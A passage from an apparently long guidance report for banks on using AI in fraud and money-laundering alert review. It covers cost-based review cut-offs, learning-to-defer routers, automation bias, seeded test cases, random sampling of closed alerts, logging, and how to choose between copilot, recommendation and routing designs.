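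One average cost can also be misleading, because some misses are much larger than others. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tested automatic approval on several sets of past transactions. Among the European card payments that the system approved, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments. A limit based only on the number of missed frauds would therefore have understated the losses. A bank can account for this by making the amount at stake in each case part of M.

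Reviewers' chance of catching a bad case also varies with the type of fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts would stop 85% of the payments made by someone who had taken over an account, but only 55% of those that a scammer had persuaded the real customer to make. With the costs above, the cut-off would be 0.24% for takeovers and 0.36% for scams. A bank would have to measure its own catch rates.

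Legal duties limit how far a bank can apply the formula. A bank that already has reason to suspect a customer can't use an expected saving of less than $40 as a reason not to report.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea behind the formula comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. With two possible answers and c = 0.2, it answers "bad" when the probability of "bad" is above 80%, answers "good" when that probability is below 20%, and declines in between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that always answering is the better policy if the penalty for declining is too high.

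Chow's rule gives nearly the same lower cut-off as the formula above. If a review costs $40 and an error costs $20,000, c is 0.2%, and the cut-off rises to 0.25% if reviewers catch only 80% of bad cases.

Chow assumed that the classifier's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were far from correct. Those researchers proposed a separate cut-off for each class. A bank could then, for example, require more certainty to close an alert than to escalate it.

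The common advice to send people the cases the AI is unsure about can go badly wrong when bad cases are rare. If "unsure" means a probability between 20% and 80%, an alert with a 5% chance of being money laundering counts as a confident "close", although reviewing it would save $800 on average. According to research that Gabani cites, routing by uncertainty can also treat groups of customers unequally. For example, a model's predictions may be less certain for recent immigrants because they have short credit histories, so these customers would wait for a human decision more often.

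Chow's rule accounts for how likely the model is to be wrong but not for whether a person would do better. Madras and colleagues made this objection in 2018 and proposed learning to defer, in which the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. If there are several reviewers, the system keeps a case when the model is more likely to be right than any of them, and otherwise sends it to the reviewer most likely to be right. In the formula, each analyst has a different s for each kind of case. A former branch employee might be the best person to judge the import firm's cash deposits but a poor choice for a complicated share trade.

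### Fraud detection with too few reviewers

Early methods for learning to defer mostly ignored the limits on people's time, so they would send every case to one analyst if that analyst was the best at all of them. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public data set for testing routers under more realistic conditions. The data set contains a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts with different skills and biases. The tests covered 300 scenarios, which varied how many cases the analysts could take and how many analysts were absent. The loss used to measure performance counted one missed fraud as much as about 19 wrongly refused applicants.

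When the model decided every case, the loss was 918. A simple router reduced the loss to about 750. It refused the riskiest 5% of applications, sent the next riskiest to randomly chosen analysts until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. More elaborate routers, which also predicted how each analyst would do on each case, reduced the loss only to about 780. They beat the simple router only when the analysts were easier to predict, for instance because they relied on fewer facts. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. A bank would probably have the same problem, since each analyst may handle only a few dozen real cases a year.

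The simulated analysts also differed in how much they relied on the model's score. The simple router's loss was about 815 with analysts who relied heavily on the score, compared with about 740 with the standard group. The two groups were similarly accurate, but analysts who followed the model tended to repeat its mistakes. This supports hiding the score from reviewers, at least until they have recorded their own judgment.

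In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues got better results by predicting who would be right. Their method learns from the whole team's past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. A solver then assigns a batch of alerts at once, within each analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, the cost of errors was equivalent to 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 when the model decided every alert. But in one of the six scenarios, the method did no better than random assignment. A bank should therefore try the simple router first and add predictions about individual analysts only if they improve results on its own cases.

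None of these tests involved real analysts. *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues) describes the expense of collecting experts' decisions as the main difficulty in training and testing such systems.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert who improves during a short warm-up and then tires. In one example, accuracy peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%. The router uses the number of cases the expert has already handled to help decide whether to send another. It beat earlier methods on image-classification tests. If a bank's analysts went from catching 80% of bad cases in the morning to 50% in the evening, the formula would raise the cut-off from 0.25% to 0.4%. A customer's chance of review would then depend on the time of day,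 so the bank would find shorter shifts easier to defend.

Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed cut-off for review with one that rises as the queue gets longer. The fixed rule also blocked the highest-scoring payments without review. With six simulated analysts, 12% of the money at stake was lost to fraud under the fixed rule and 22% under the adjustable one. With three analysts, losses rose to just under a third of the money under both rules, although 77% of alerts ran out of time under the fixed rule and 12% under the adjustable one.

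Under the fixed rule, the share of alerts that ran out of time also rose sharply as the team shrank, from about 2% with six analysts to 19% with five and 59% with four. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast and how accurately analysts work, but they show why a bank should not plan for a team just large enough for an average day.

The adjustable cut-off failed in a different way when the researchers made the model less accurate. Many scores bunched at the top of the scale, so the cut-off had no room to rise, and about 99% of its alerts ran out of time. With the weakest model, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days because it refused everything with the maximum score. A router therefore needs a daily limit on how many cases it can block or close, and it needs to warn someone when it reaches that limit.

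### What routing does to the people in the queue

Routing removes automation bias from the cases it closes, because no analyst reviews them and so none can defer to the AI. For the same reason, no analyst can notice the model's mistakes on those cases. An analyst who wrongly accepts a proposal to close the import firm's alert might still remember it when a similar one arrives next month, but if the routing system closes the alert itself, no analyst will have seen it.

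Routing leaves analysts with a queue in which a higher share of alerts deserve escalation. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 50,000 alerts deserve it, or 1 in 25. If the router closes 30,000 alerts, including 150 that should have been escalated, the 20,000 left for analysts include 1,850 that deserve escalation, or about 1 in 11. Finding these alerts more often may help analysts stay attentive.

The queue also becomes harder because the router has removed most of the easy cases. Suppose analysts used to spend two minutes on each alert that the router now closes, and they spend five minutes and 45 seconds on each of the others. At the old average of three and a half minutes, an analyst could review 120 alerts in a seven-hour day. After routing, an analyst can review only 73. If the bank keeps the target of 120, analysts will have to rush the cases it wanted them to examine carefully.

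Comparisons between analysts also become unfair. Alves and colleagues (2024) warn that a system might send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, lowering that analyst's measured performance and raising that of weaker colleagues. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly selected cases and judging their performance on those. The results would also help retrain the router as analysts' skills change.

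Simulated analysts don't wonder why they were sent a case, so these studies can't show how that affects real analysts. An analyst who knows how the router works knows that the model scored the case as risky. This is useful information, but the analyst may count the same evidence twice, treating deposits just under $10,000 as one reason for suspicion and the routing as another, even though the router sent the case because of those deposits. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated overlapping evidence as independent. In a bank, this would probably cause more needless escalations. Mixing some unmarked low-scoring cases into the queue would make a case's arrival weaker evidence of guilt.

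Reviewing low-scoring cases would also help analysts stay in practice. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of shops with innocent cash deposits has a good idea of what normal takings look like. A new analyst who sees only the alerts the router passes on may never learn this and may find every cash business suspicious. The bank will also need people who can handle ordinary cases if it ever has to switch the router off.

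The model needs a similar safeguard. Alves and colleagues trained theirs on all the alerts, including those it would normally pass to people. They argued that a model specialised in the alerts it keeps would be vulnerable if analysts became unavailable and it had to decide the rest as well.

### How routers fail, and what to do about it

The most basic problem is that the bank usually learns the right answer only for cases that people review. After the system closes the import firm's alert, the bank's records show no sign of crime. If the data team treats closed alerts as innocent when it retrains the model, the model will learn that small wholesalers who deposit just under $10,000 are safe, and it might score the next such firm 9 instead of 14.

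A warning sign is a report that gives the router's accuracy without explaining how anyone knows the right answer for the closed cases. The bank should label those cases "unknown" in its training data and look for later evidence about them, such as police requests or fraud reports from other banks. It also needs people to review a random sample of the closed cases.

Deng proves that better analysis of scores and old results can't replace fresh evidence. Two banks could have identical customers, scores and past results, yet every alert the router closed today could be innocent at one bank and criminal at the other. Because neither bank has looked at those alerts, their records are the same, and any calculation based on the records will give both banks the same answer. Random checks provide some of the missing evidence, but their results arrive late, so the bank also needs an assumption about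 how much the risk could have changed since the cases it checked.

Those checks use some of the time that routing saves. Deng simulated them in tests on online payments. With a 5% checking rate, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. A 10% rate cut the total to 23.2%, while a 30% rate raised it to 37.6%. The best rate was different for other data, so a bank should test several before choosing one.

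Drift is a change in customers, crimes or products that makes an old model less accurate. One sign is an unexplained change in the share of cases that score below the cut-off, such as a rise from 60% to 70% over a few months. But stable scores don't rule out drift, because the model may give a new type of crime the same scores as ordinary business.

The remedy is to restrict how long the bank relies on the evidence for the cut-off. Deng's method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence to the estimated risk, and sends cases back to people when the total exceeds the bank's limit. With no allowance, the system could automate 84.4% of the online payments. With an allowance that grew each day by 2.5% of the bank's limit, the share fell to 5.4%. On a set of synthetic account applications, an allowance of 10% per month still left 99% automated. Each process owner therefore has to justify an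 allowance for their own task, and should do so before seeing the results of the checks.

Customers can also learn where the cut-off is. Much as structuring exploits a fixed limit, a launderer can probe a router by trying different amounts across several accounts and repeating whatever goes through. A bank may notice an unusual number of cases just below the cut-off, or several linked accounts with nearly the same score.

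Keeping the cut-off secret helps for a while, but random review is a stronger defence because any alert can be reviewed, whatever its score. If people review 2% of closed alerts at random, a launderer who triggers 50 of them has about a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed. The bank should also score linked accounts together, so that launderers gain less by splitting money between them.

Staffing can distort the cut-off too. U.S. Bank limited its alerts to suit its staff, and a router makes this easy to repeat because raising the cut-off from 20 to 25 shortens the queue overnight. Warning signs are a cut-off that moves with headcount or holidays, or a queue that stays the same length while the number of alerts rises. To prevent this, the process owner should work out the cut-off from the costs, then calculate how many reviewers it requires. If a staff shortage pushes the cut-off from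 0.25% to 1%, the bank will not review an alert with a 0.9% chance of being bad. Skipping that review saves $40 but gives up an expected $144, so the bank has good reason to hire more reviewers.

Instant payments can't wait for new staff, so it makes sense to let the cut-off rise automatically when the queue is long, within limits that the process owner has approved. Alerts about past transactions can often wait a few days, so a bank has time to arrange overtime or borrow analysts from another team. If the bank still has to raise the cut-off, the process owner should sign an estimate of the extra false clears and set a date for lowering the cut-off again. Analysts can then review the alerts that the system closed in the meantime.

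## Test whether the human review works

To judge whether a review is worth having, a bank has to measure its own results, such as the share of wrong recommendations its reviewers correct. Bankers talked a lot about inattentive reviewers in 2026, but mostly without such figures.

### What bankers and regulators reported in 2026

A June 2026 American Banker article, *Another potential AI problem*, described reviewers who stop paying attention because the AI they check is nearly always right. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told the newspaper that AI output has become so good that he can see where "verification doesn't happen like it should". The article also cited a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% of whom named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework.

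The survey is the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), which Wolters Kluwer, a seller of compliance software, carried out in April. Respondents picked one of four risks, and misaligned incentives came second with 27%. The result shows what bankers worry about, not how often reviewers miss errors. Nobody quoted in the article describes a bank that has tested its reviewers.

The FSB's June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that firms investigate people who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. The officials in Alexander's report called human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. A bank can test whether such oversight is inadequate in its own process.

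### The test, step by step

The bank first has to define a correct outcome. For an alert, a workable definition is the decision a careful investigator would have made with enough time and all the evidence the bank held or could easily have obtained. The teller's note about the import firm counts as evidence here, since the analyst could have rung the branch. The bank can't define a correct outcome by whether the customer turned out to be a criminal, because it rarely learns that.

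Two experienced investigators can judge each test case separately, without seeing the AI's output, and a third can settle disagreements. Cases they still disagree on belong in a separate set, because marking an analyst wrong makes little sense when experts can't agree on the answer. Past decisions are a poor answer key, since analysts may have reached them by accepting the AI's proposals.

Next, the bank tests the analysts alone and the AI alone on the same cases. The analysts need their usual time limit and workload, because the test will overstate how well someone performs if they get ten minutes per alert instead of the three and a half they get at work.

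The third step is to measure how accurately people work with the AI. Half the analysts can judge the first batch of cases alone and the second with the AI, while the other half do the reverse, so that no analyst sees a case twice. Analysts using the AI have to make fewer errors than either the analysts alone or the AI alone. Suppose people alone make 80 errors per 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 50 and the two together make 60. A vendor could truthfully claim that the AI had made the analysts more accurate, but the bank would have had fewer errors by letting the AI decide.

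Test sets usually contain far more errors than a live queue, so the bank must recalculate the results using the live error rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors. If every disagreement had been an override, review would have cut the errors in 1,000 outputs from 250 to 215. With only 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same disagreement rates would have raised the number to 123.

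The experts also often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating. A test should therefore score both the final decision and whether the reviewer noticed the problem.

Finally, the bank monitors the review in live use, because people behave differently when they know they are in a test, and their attention can fade over months. The FSB suggests giving this job to staff who did not help design or develop the system. The bank needs to repeat the earlier steps whenever it changes the model, the screen or the time limit.

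### Why an override rate proves little

Many firms monitor review by counting overrides because overrides are easy to count. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each team overrides 49.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 19 | 39 |
| Errors remaining | 39 | 79 |

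Both teams override the AI in 4.9% of cases. Team A's overrides remove 11 errors, while Team B's add 29, so Team B would do less harm by accepting every AI output.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 49 to 20 after an upgrade, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped looking for them.

An extreme override rate is still a useful warning sign. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an analyst who has overridden none of the last 3,000 has accepted about 150 wrong ones. But the bank can know that only if it has measured the 5% error rate without relying on overrides.

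### Building seeded cases

A seeded case is one with a known correct answer, placed in a reviewer's queue to test whether the reviewer catches errors. Airports use a similar test called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

The best test cases are old ones in which the bank's own AI made a mistake that somebody later found. A copy of the import firm's alert would work well, with the proposal to close it on the screen and the teller's note in the branch system. The bank should also include cases in which the AI's recommendation is correct, so that it can measure how often reviewers override the AI by mistake. Airport screening data often lack the equivalent measure, because they record how many fake weapons a screener found but not how often the screener stopped a harmless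 bag.

Analysts will learn to spot seeded cases if they can. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* warns that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the test. In a bank, the giveaway might be a customer who exists in only one system, or a file a colleague remembers from last month. So the case has to appear in every system an analyst might check, and someone at the branch has to be ready to answer if the analyst calls. The bank also needs to retire each case after a few uses. Like airport screeners, staff can know that seeding happens without knowing which cases are seeded.

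### Keeping a fake case from becoming a real report

If an analyst correctly escalates a seeded case, the bank could end up reporting a crime that never happened. Airports deal with the equivalent problem by revealing the fake immediately. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that stopped the conveyor belt when a screener missed a projected item, told the screener about the miss and directed them to search the bag.

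A bank can intercept a seeded case when the analyst submits a decision on it. The software checks every submission against a list of seeded cases that analysts can't see, and stops any match before anyone freezes an account, writes to a customer or starts a second-line investigation. The system that files SARs should check the same list separately, in case the first check fails. Somebody also needs to confirm each day that every seeded case is either withdrawn or still open, and to keep seeded cases out of the model's training data and the bank's alert statistics.

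Planting a wrong recommendation on a live alert is riskier than planting it on a copy of one, because an analyst who accepts it has closed a real case. The bank would then have to put the alert back in the queue with the AI's actual recommendation. Similarly, airport screeners who find a projected item have to examine the same bag again without it.

### How many seeded cases are enough?

The number of seeded errors a bank needs depends on whether it wants to judge a team or a person. If a team catches 60 of 100 seeded errors, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, the bank needs about 350 seeded errors before a change to the review process and about 350 after it.

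Judging individuals takes much more data. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners rather than luck. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

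A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, gives the number of cases needed. Multiplying the number of cases by k changes a reliability of r to

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 seeded errors give a reliability of 0.7, then about 171 give 0.8 and about 386 give 0.9. An analyst who handles 120 alerts a day, 2% of them seeded errors, would see 100 seeded errors in two months and 386 in eight. At the same 2% rate, an investigator who completes five cases a week would need about 19 years to see 100, so a bank can judge its investigators only as a group. An earlier airport study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommended pooling data and using a large, representative set of items.

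More test cases are also needed if the cases are too easy. By the end of the four years, most screeners scored so highly that it took 189 images to reach 0.7. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

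Scores on seeded items give some indication of real performance. Screeners who found more projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But detection rates were lower in the covert tests, averaging 79%. A bank whose analysts catch 80% of seeded errors should assume that they catch a smaller share of real ones.

### Does seeding make reviewers better?

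People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage test in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Seeding errors makes them less rare, so it may improve detection as well as measure it.

The most promising results come from short bursts of searching in which targets are common and people get feedback. In one experiment that Chen and Howe review, people searched 1,000 bag images, 2% of which contained a target. Among these images, the researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 in which half had a target and participants learned whether they were right. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this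 was the only one of seven remedies in that research to increase detection. Two later studies, of professional baggage screeners and of staff who check cervical smears, found that bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless items.

Chen and Howe tested constant seeding, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Their participants were young adults who looked for letters and, in a second experiment, for simulated tumours. Compared with having two people read each image, seeding seemed to increase both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling images with a target from those without. Seeded targets also have to resemble the real one. In research they cite, frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer one, but showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.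 Seeding wrong dates is therefore unlikely to make analysts better at noticing structuring.

Evidence from identity checks, which are closer to onboarding, is discouraging. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when fakes were rare, and that its data do not support using feedback to fix the problem.

The case for seeding as a way to improve reviewers is therefore rather weak. In the experiments where it helped, targets appeared in around half the images, at least for a while, whereas airports project items onto only 1 to 4% of bags. A burst of 40 alerts would take up a third of an analyst's day, and its effect fades within a few dozen cases. The American Banker article reports a consultant's advice to inject errors into AI output and track whether reviewers notice, but offers no evidence that this raises detection. A bank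 has good reason to seed cases to measure its reviewers' performance. If it also hopes to improve that performance, it should check that mistaken overrides don't rise faster than corrections.

### Blind second review

Seeded cases test only whether reviewers catch the errors that somebody thought to plant. To find other errors, the bank can give a random sample of finished cases to a second reviewer, who sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include accepted recommendations as well as overrides.

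A high rate of agreement means little when most alerts are false alarms. Two people who each closed a random 96% of alerts would still agree about 92% of the time. The disagreements are more informative, and a third person should decide who was right in each case.

Second reviewers also tend to miss the same errors as first reviewers, as research reviewed by Chen and Howe found for rare targets. Suppose first reviewers missed 20 errors, and second reviewers catch 60% of errors in general but only 40% of those a colleague has missed. The second reviewers will find eight, and if the bank assumes that is 60% of the missed errors, it will estimate that there were about 13 instead of 20.

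Some of the overlap occurs because both people read the same page. A few of the sampled cases should therefore get a full investigation, including calling the branch and searching the original records.

### Sampling cleared cases

Random sampling also lets a bank estimate an upper limit on the share of cleared cases that are false clears. If that share is p, a random sample of n cleared cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none. If the sample contains none, the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3 ÷ n. A sample of 300 with no false clears therefore gives a limit of about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 with none.

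A manager who reports no misses in a random sample of 300 closed alerts has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. For the hypothetical router that closes 30,000 alerts a year, 1% would be 300 false clears. The router actually makes 150, and a random sample of 300 would still contain no false clears about 22% of the time.

At $40 a review, checking 3,000 cases would cost $120,000 and find 15 false clears on average. If it found 15, the bank could estimate the year's total at between about 80 and 250. That range is wide, but an executive could use it to judge whether the cut-off is roughly as safe as they were told when they approved it.

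These limits assume that the people checking the sample recognise every miss. If they catch only 80%, finding no misses in a sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.25%. The sample also has to be random. A bank can check more of the cases just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, as long as it also samples the lower scores and weights each group by its size.

### What to log, and what time can show

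To explain a missed error months later, the bank needs to know what the reviewer had in front of them. For each case, the log should cover:

- what the screen showed, including the AI's exact words, any score or confidence figure, and the model version;
- when the reviewer opened the case, how long they had it open, and how far into their shift they were;
- which records and links they opened, and in what order;
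- what changed, including any provisional view, edits to the AI's draft, the final decision and the reasons.

How long a reviewer has been on shift matters because attention can fade quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, cites a study of seeded images in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes.

The list of opened records is probably the most useful entry. Lijo tested an AI reviewer, varying how many source figures it could look up before approving a brief. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may differ, but an analyst who never opened the onboarding form can't have compared it with the deposits. Opening the form doesn't prove that the analyst read it, though.

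Time per case has the same limitation. A very short time can rule out a proper review, because nobody can read four documents and ring a branch in 20 seconds. A long time proves little, because the analyst may have left the file open while doing something else. Extra time also doesn't guarantee fewer misses. In research that Chen and Howe cite, forcing people to search for longer did not help with difficult targets. In their own letter-search experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there with seeding and 13.5 seconds without it, but seeding did not make them clearly better at telling targets from harmless images.

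It makes sense to compare an analyst's review times with their own earlier times on similar cases, and to use seeded cases to check any sudden drop. A minimum time per case would mostly lead analysts to leave files open longer, not to review them more carefully.

### Matching the measure to the design

| Design | Main measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Share of important omissions that the person finds | Remove a fact from the AI's summary and leave it in the source records |
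| Recommendation plus review | Share of wrong recommendations accepted, alongside the share of right ones overturned | Seed wrong and right recommendations, counting "close" and "escalate" separately |
| Routing | Share of automatically closed cases that are false clears | Investigate a random sample of closed cases |

Analysts using a copilot may do badly on this measure even if they are conscientious. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Having a second AI check for omissions may not solve this. The paper tested five kinds of remedy for AI judges that overlook omissions in clinical notes, and none made the judges reliable enough to use on a single note.

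For recommendation designs, the most direct measure of automation bias is how often reviewers accept wrong advice. The bank should never report this measure alone, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation would get a perfect score.

For routing, seeded cases in the analysts' queue don't test how the system handles cases that never reach it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of SNAP, the US food benefit programme, in which the AI couldn't detect some types of error. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 27. A router that can't read branch notes similarly can't detect a false clear like the import firm's.

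## Choose a design for a given task

Test results tell a bank how many errors its reviewers catch. To choose a design, it also has to consider the law, the harm that errors do and the number of staff it can hire. It should take these questions in order, because an early answer can rule out a design that would later look attractively cheap:

1. Does the law require a person to decide each case?
2. Can the firm reverse an error, and who bears the cost?
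3. Will the firm learn that it made an error?
4. Is the AI better than staff at this task, and on which cases?
5. Can a reviewer check an output faster than they could do the work?
6. What volume must the firm handle?

The bank should answer these questions separately for each outcome. The same loan officer may approve and refuse loans, but a bad loan and a wrongful refusal harm different people, and the law treats them differently. Closing an alert and escalating it differ in the same way.

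### Law, reversal and feedback

If the law requires a person to decide a given outcome, the bank can't let a router settle it. The bank can use a copilot, or a recommendation if tests show that the human review is genuine. If the law doesn't require a person, the bank can use any of the three designs. The process owner should write down the exact legal provision, because staff may keep repeating that "legal wants a human" long after they have forgotten which decisions the advice covered. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which work an organisation should leave to people, has fields for this provision, what it would take to reverse a decision, and whether a manual backup exists.

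Reversibility comes next because it limits how much harm a mistake can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds and defends software, ranks it above four other criteria for automating an action because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) grade AI agents' actions by reversibility in their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They class writing a narrative for a person to use as fully reversible, closing a case as semi-reversible, and filing a suspicious activity report as irreversible, with legal effect.

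They also grade recommending and routing as fully reversible. That seems right for a router that only sorts a queue, but not for one that closes alerts, because closing an alert closes the case. Even "semi-reversible" may overstate how easily a bank can undo a false clear. The bank can reopen the import firm's alert only if somebody notices the mistake, and by then the money is abroad.

A design's name is a poor guide to this risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read files is less dangerous than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

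An error may also harm someone other than the bank. A bank that approves a bad loan loses its own money, so it has good reason to set the cut-off carefully. If it wrongly refuses an applicant or fails to notice the proceeds of a fraud, the applicant or the fraud victim bears a loss that may never appear in the bank's accounts, while the bank keeps the savings from employing fewer reviewers. Routing suits errors that the bank can undo and whose losses it bears itself. If an error is permanent or harms outsiders, a copilot is the safer default, and a recommendation design is acceptable if reviewers catch enough of the wrong recommendations.

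If errors come to light within months, as bad loans do, the bank can start with routing and correct the cut-off as results arrive. False clears mostly stay hidden, so the bank has to budget for random checks of closed cases. If it can't afford them, it shouldn't let a router close cases. A copilot doesn't reveal the bank's mistakes either, but twenty analysts will make somewhat different ones, whereas a router repeats its mistake on every similar case.

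### Accuracy, checking time and volume

Research supports testing the AI alone as well as with staff. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

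Studies found that AI assistance helped people most when the AI performed better than they did, which is also when handing the work over to the AI becomes tempting. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that dividing the work caused the better results, and few resemble alert review. Still, they give a bank reason to try splitting the work before asking a person to check everything.

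The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how to choose which cases to send to people and which to leave to the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people who saw that estimate judged 62% of these statements correctly, compared with 50% for the AI alone. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best policy sent people only the statements that the AI gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true.

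The researchers then estimated the effect of using a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy those people added fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would have reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%. The participants were members of the public checking facts, and the estimate assumes they would treat the new model's predictions as they had treated the old one's. The 33% to 69% range also doesn't apply to alerts, where even a low risk can justify a review.

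Information that the analyst has and the AI lacks also affects the choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count overlapping evidence twice, as the radiologists did. If the overlap is severe, the AI alone becomes the best choice as soon as it is more accurate than the person. With less overlap, the AI must be clearly more accurate than the person before it outperforms that person working with its help. A process owner should therefore ask what analysts can find out that the AI can't. If they can't find out anything more in the time they are given, a recommendation has little advantage over routing.

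A copilot suits tasks in which staff are better than the AI on most cases. Routing suits tasks in which the bank can identify in advance the cases that the AI handles better. A recommendation suits tasks in which reviewers have information the AI lacks and can check a proposal much faster than they could do the work themselves.

Checking a draft isn't always faster than doing the work from scratch. Lijo found that having a stronger model check a cheap AI model's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model do the whole job. How quickly an analyst can check an AI's proposal depends on what it proposes. The analyst may need only one or two damning facts to confirm that an alert should be escalated, but to confirm that it should be closed, they have to look for evidence the AI didn't mention, which can be most of the original work.

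Volume comes last because it shows what the bank can afford, and a bank that starts with it will tend to find reasons to consider the affordable design safe. High volume favours routing, and low volume makes a copilot practical. If the earlier answers point to a copilot and the bank can't staff it, the process owner should raise that conflict with the senior executive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that when the decision window is shorter than the time a competent person needs, approving each action isn't an option, and the choice is between bounded automation and no automation.

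### An invented workload: 10,000 alerts

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts, of which 400 should lead to a report. Its AI proposes escalating 360 of those 400, along with 960 that should not lead to a report. It proposes closing the remaining 8,680, including 40 that it should have escalated. These numbers are all assumptions, and a bank would have to replace them with its own measurements.

With a copilot, analysts spend 20 minutes on each alert, or 3,333 hours in total, and miss 40 of the 400.

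With recommendation plus review, analysts spend 8 minutes on each proposed closure and 30 minutes on each proposed escalation, for a total of 1,817 hours. They catch a quarter of the 40 wrong closures, which leaves 30 misses. They also wrongly close 5% of the 360 alerts that the AI correctly recommended escalating, which adds 18 misses, for a total of 48. Catching only a quarter of the wrong closures is plausible because a call to the branch takes ten minutes and analysts spend eight on each closure.

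With routing, the system closes the 8,680 alerts, and analysts spend 30 minutes on each of the other 1,320, or 660 hours. The analysts make the same 18 mistakes, and nobody catches the system's 40 wrong closures, so the bank misses 58 in total.

| | Copilot | Recommendation plus review | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 3,333 | 1,817 | 660 |
| Reports missed | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| Staff hours if the AI catches only 280 | 3,333 | 1,788 | 620 |
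| Reports missed if the AI catches only 280 | 40, if staff judge independently of the AI | 104 | 134 |

Recommendation differs from routing here only in adding a review of closures, which takes 1,157 hours and recovers 10 reports, or about 116 hours per report. Moving from recommendation to copilot takes another 1,516 hours and prevents 8 more misses, or about 190 hours per miss prevented.

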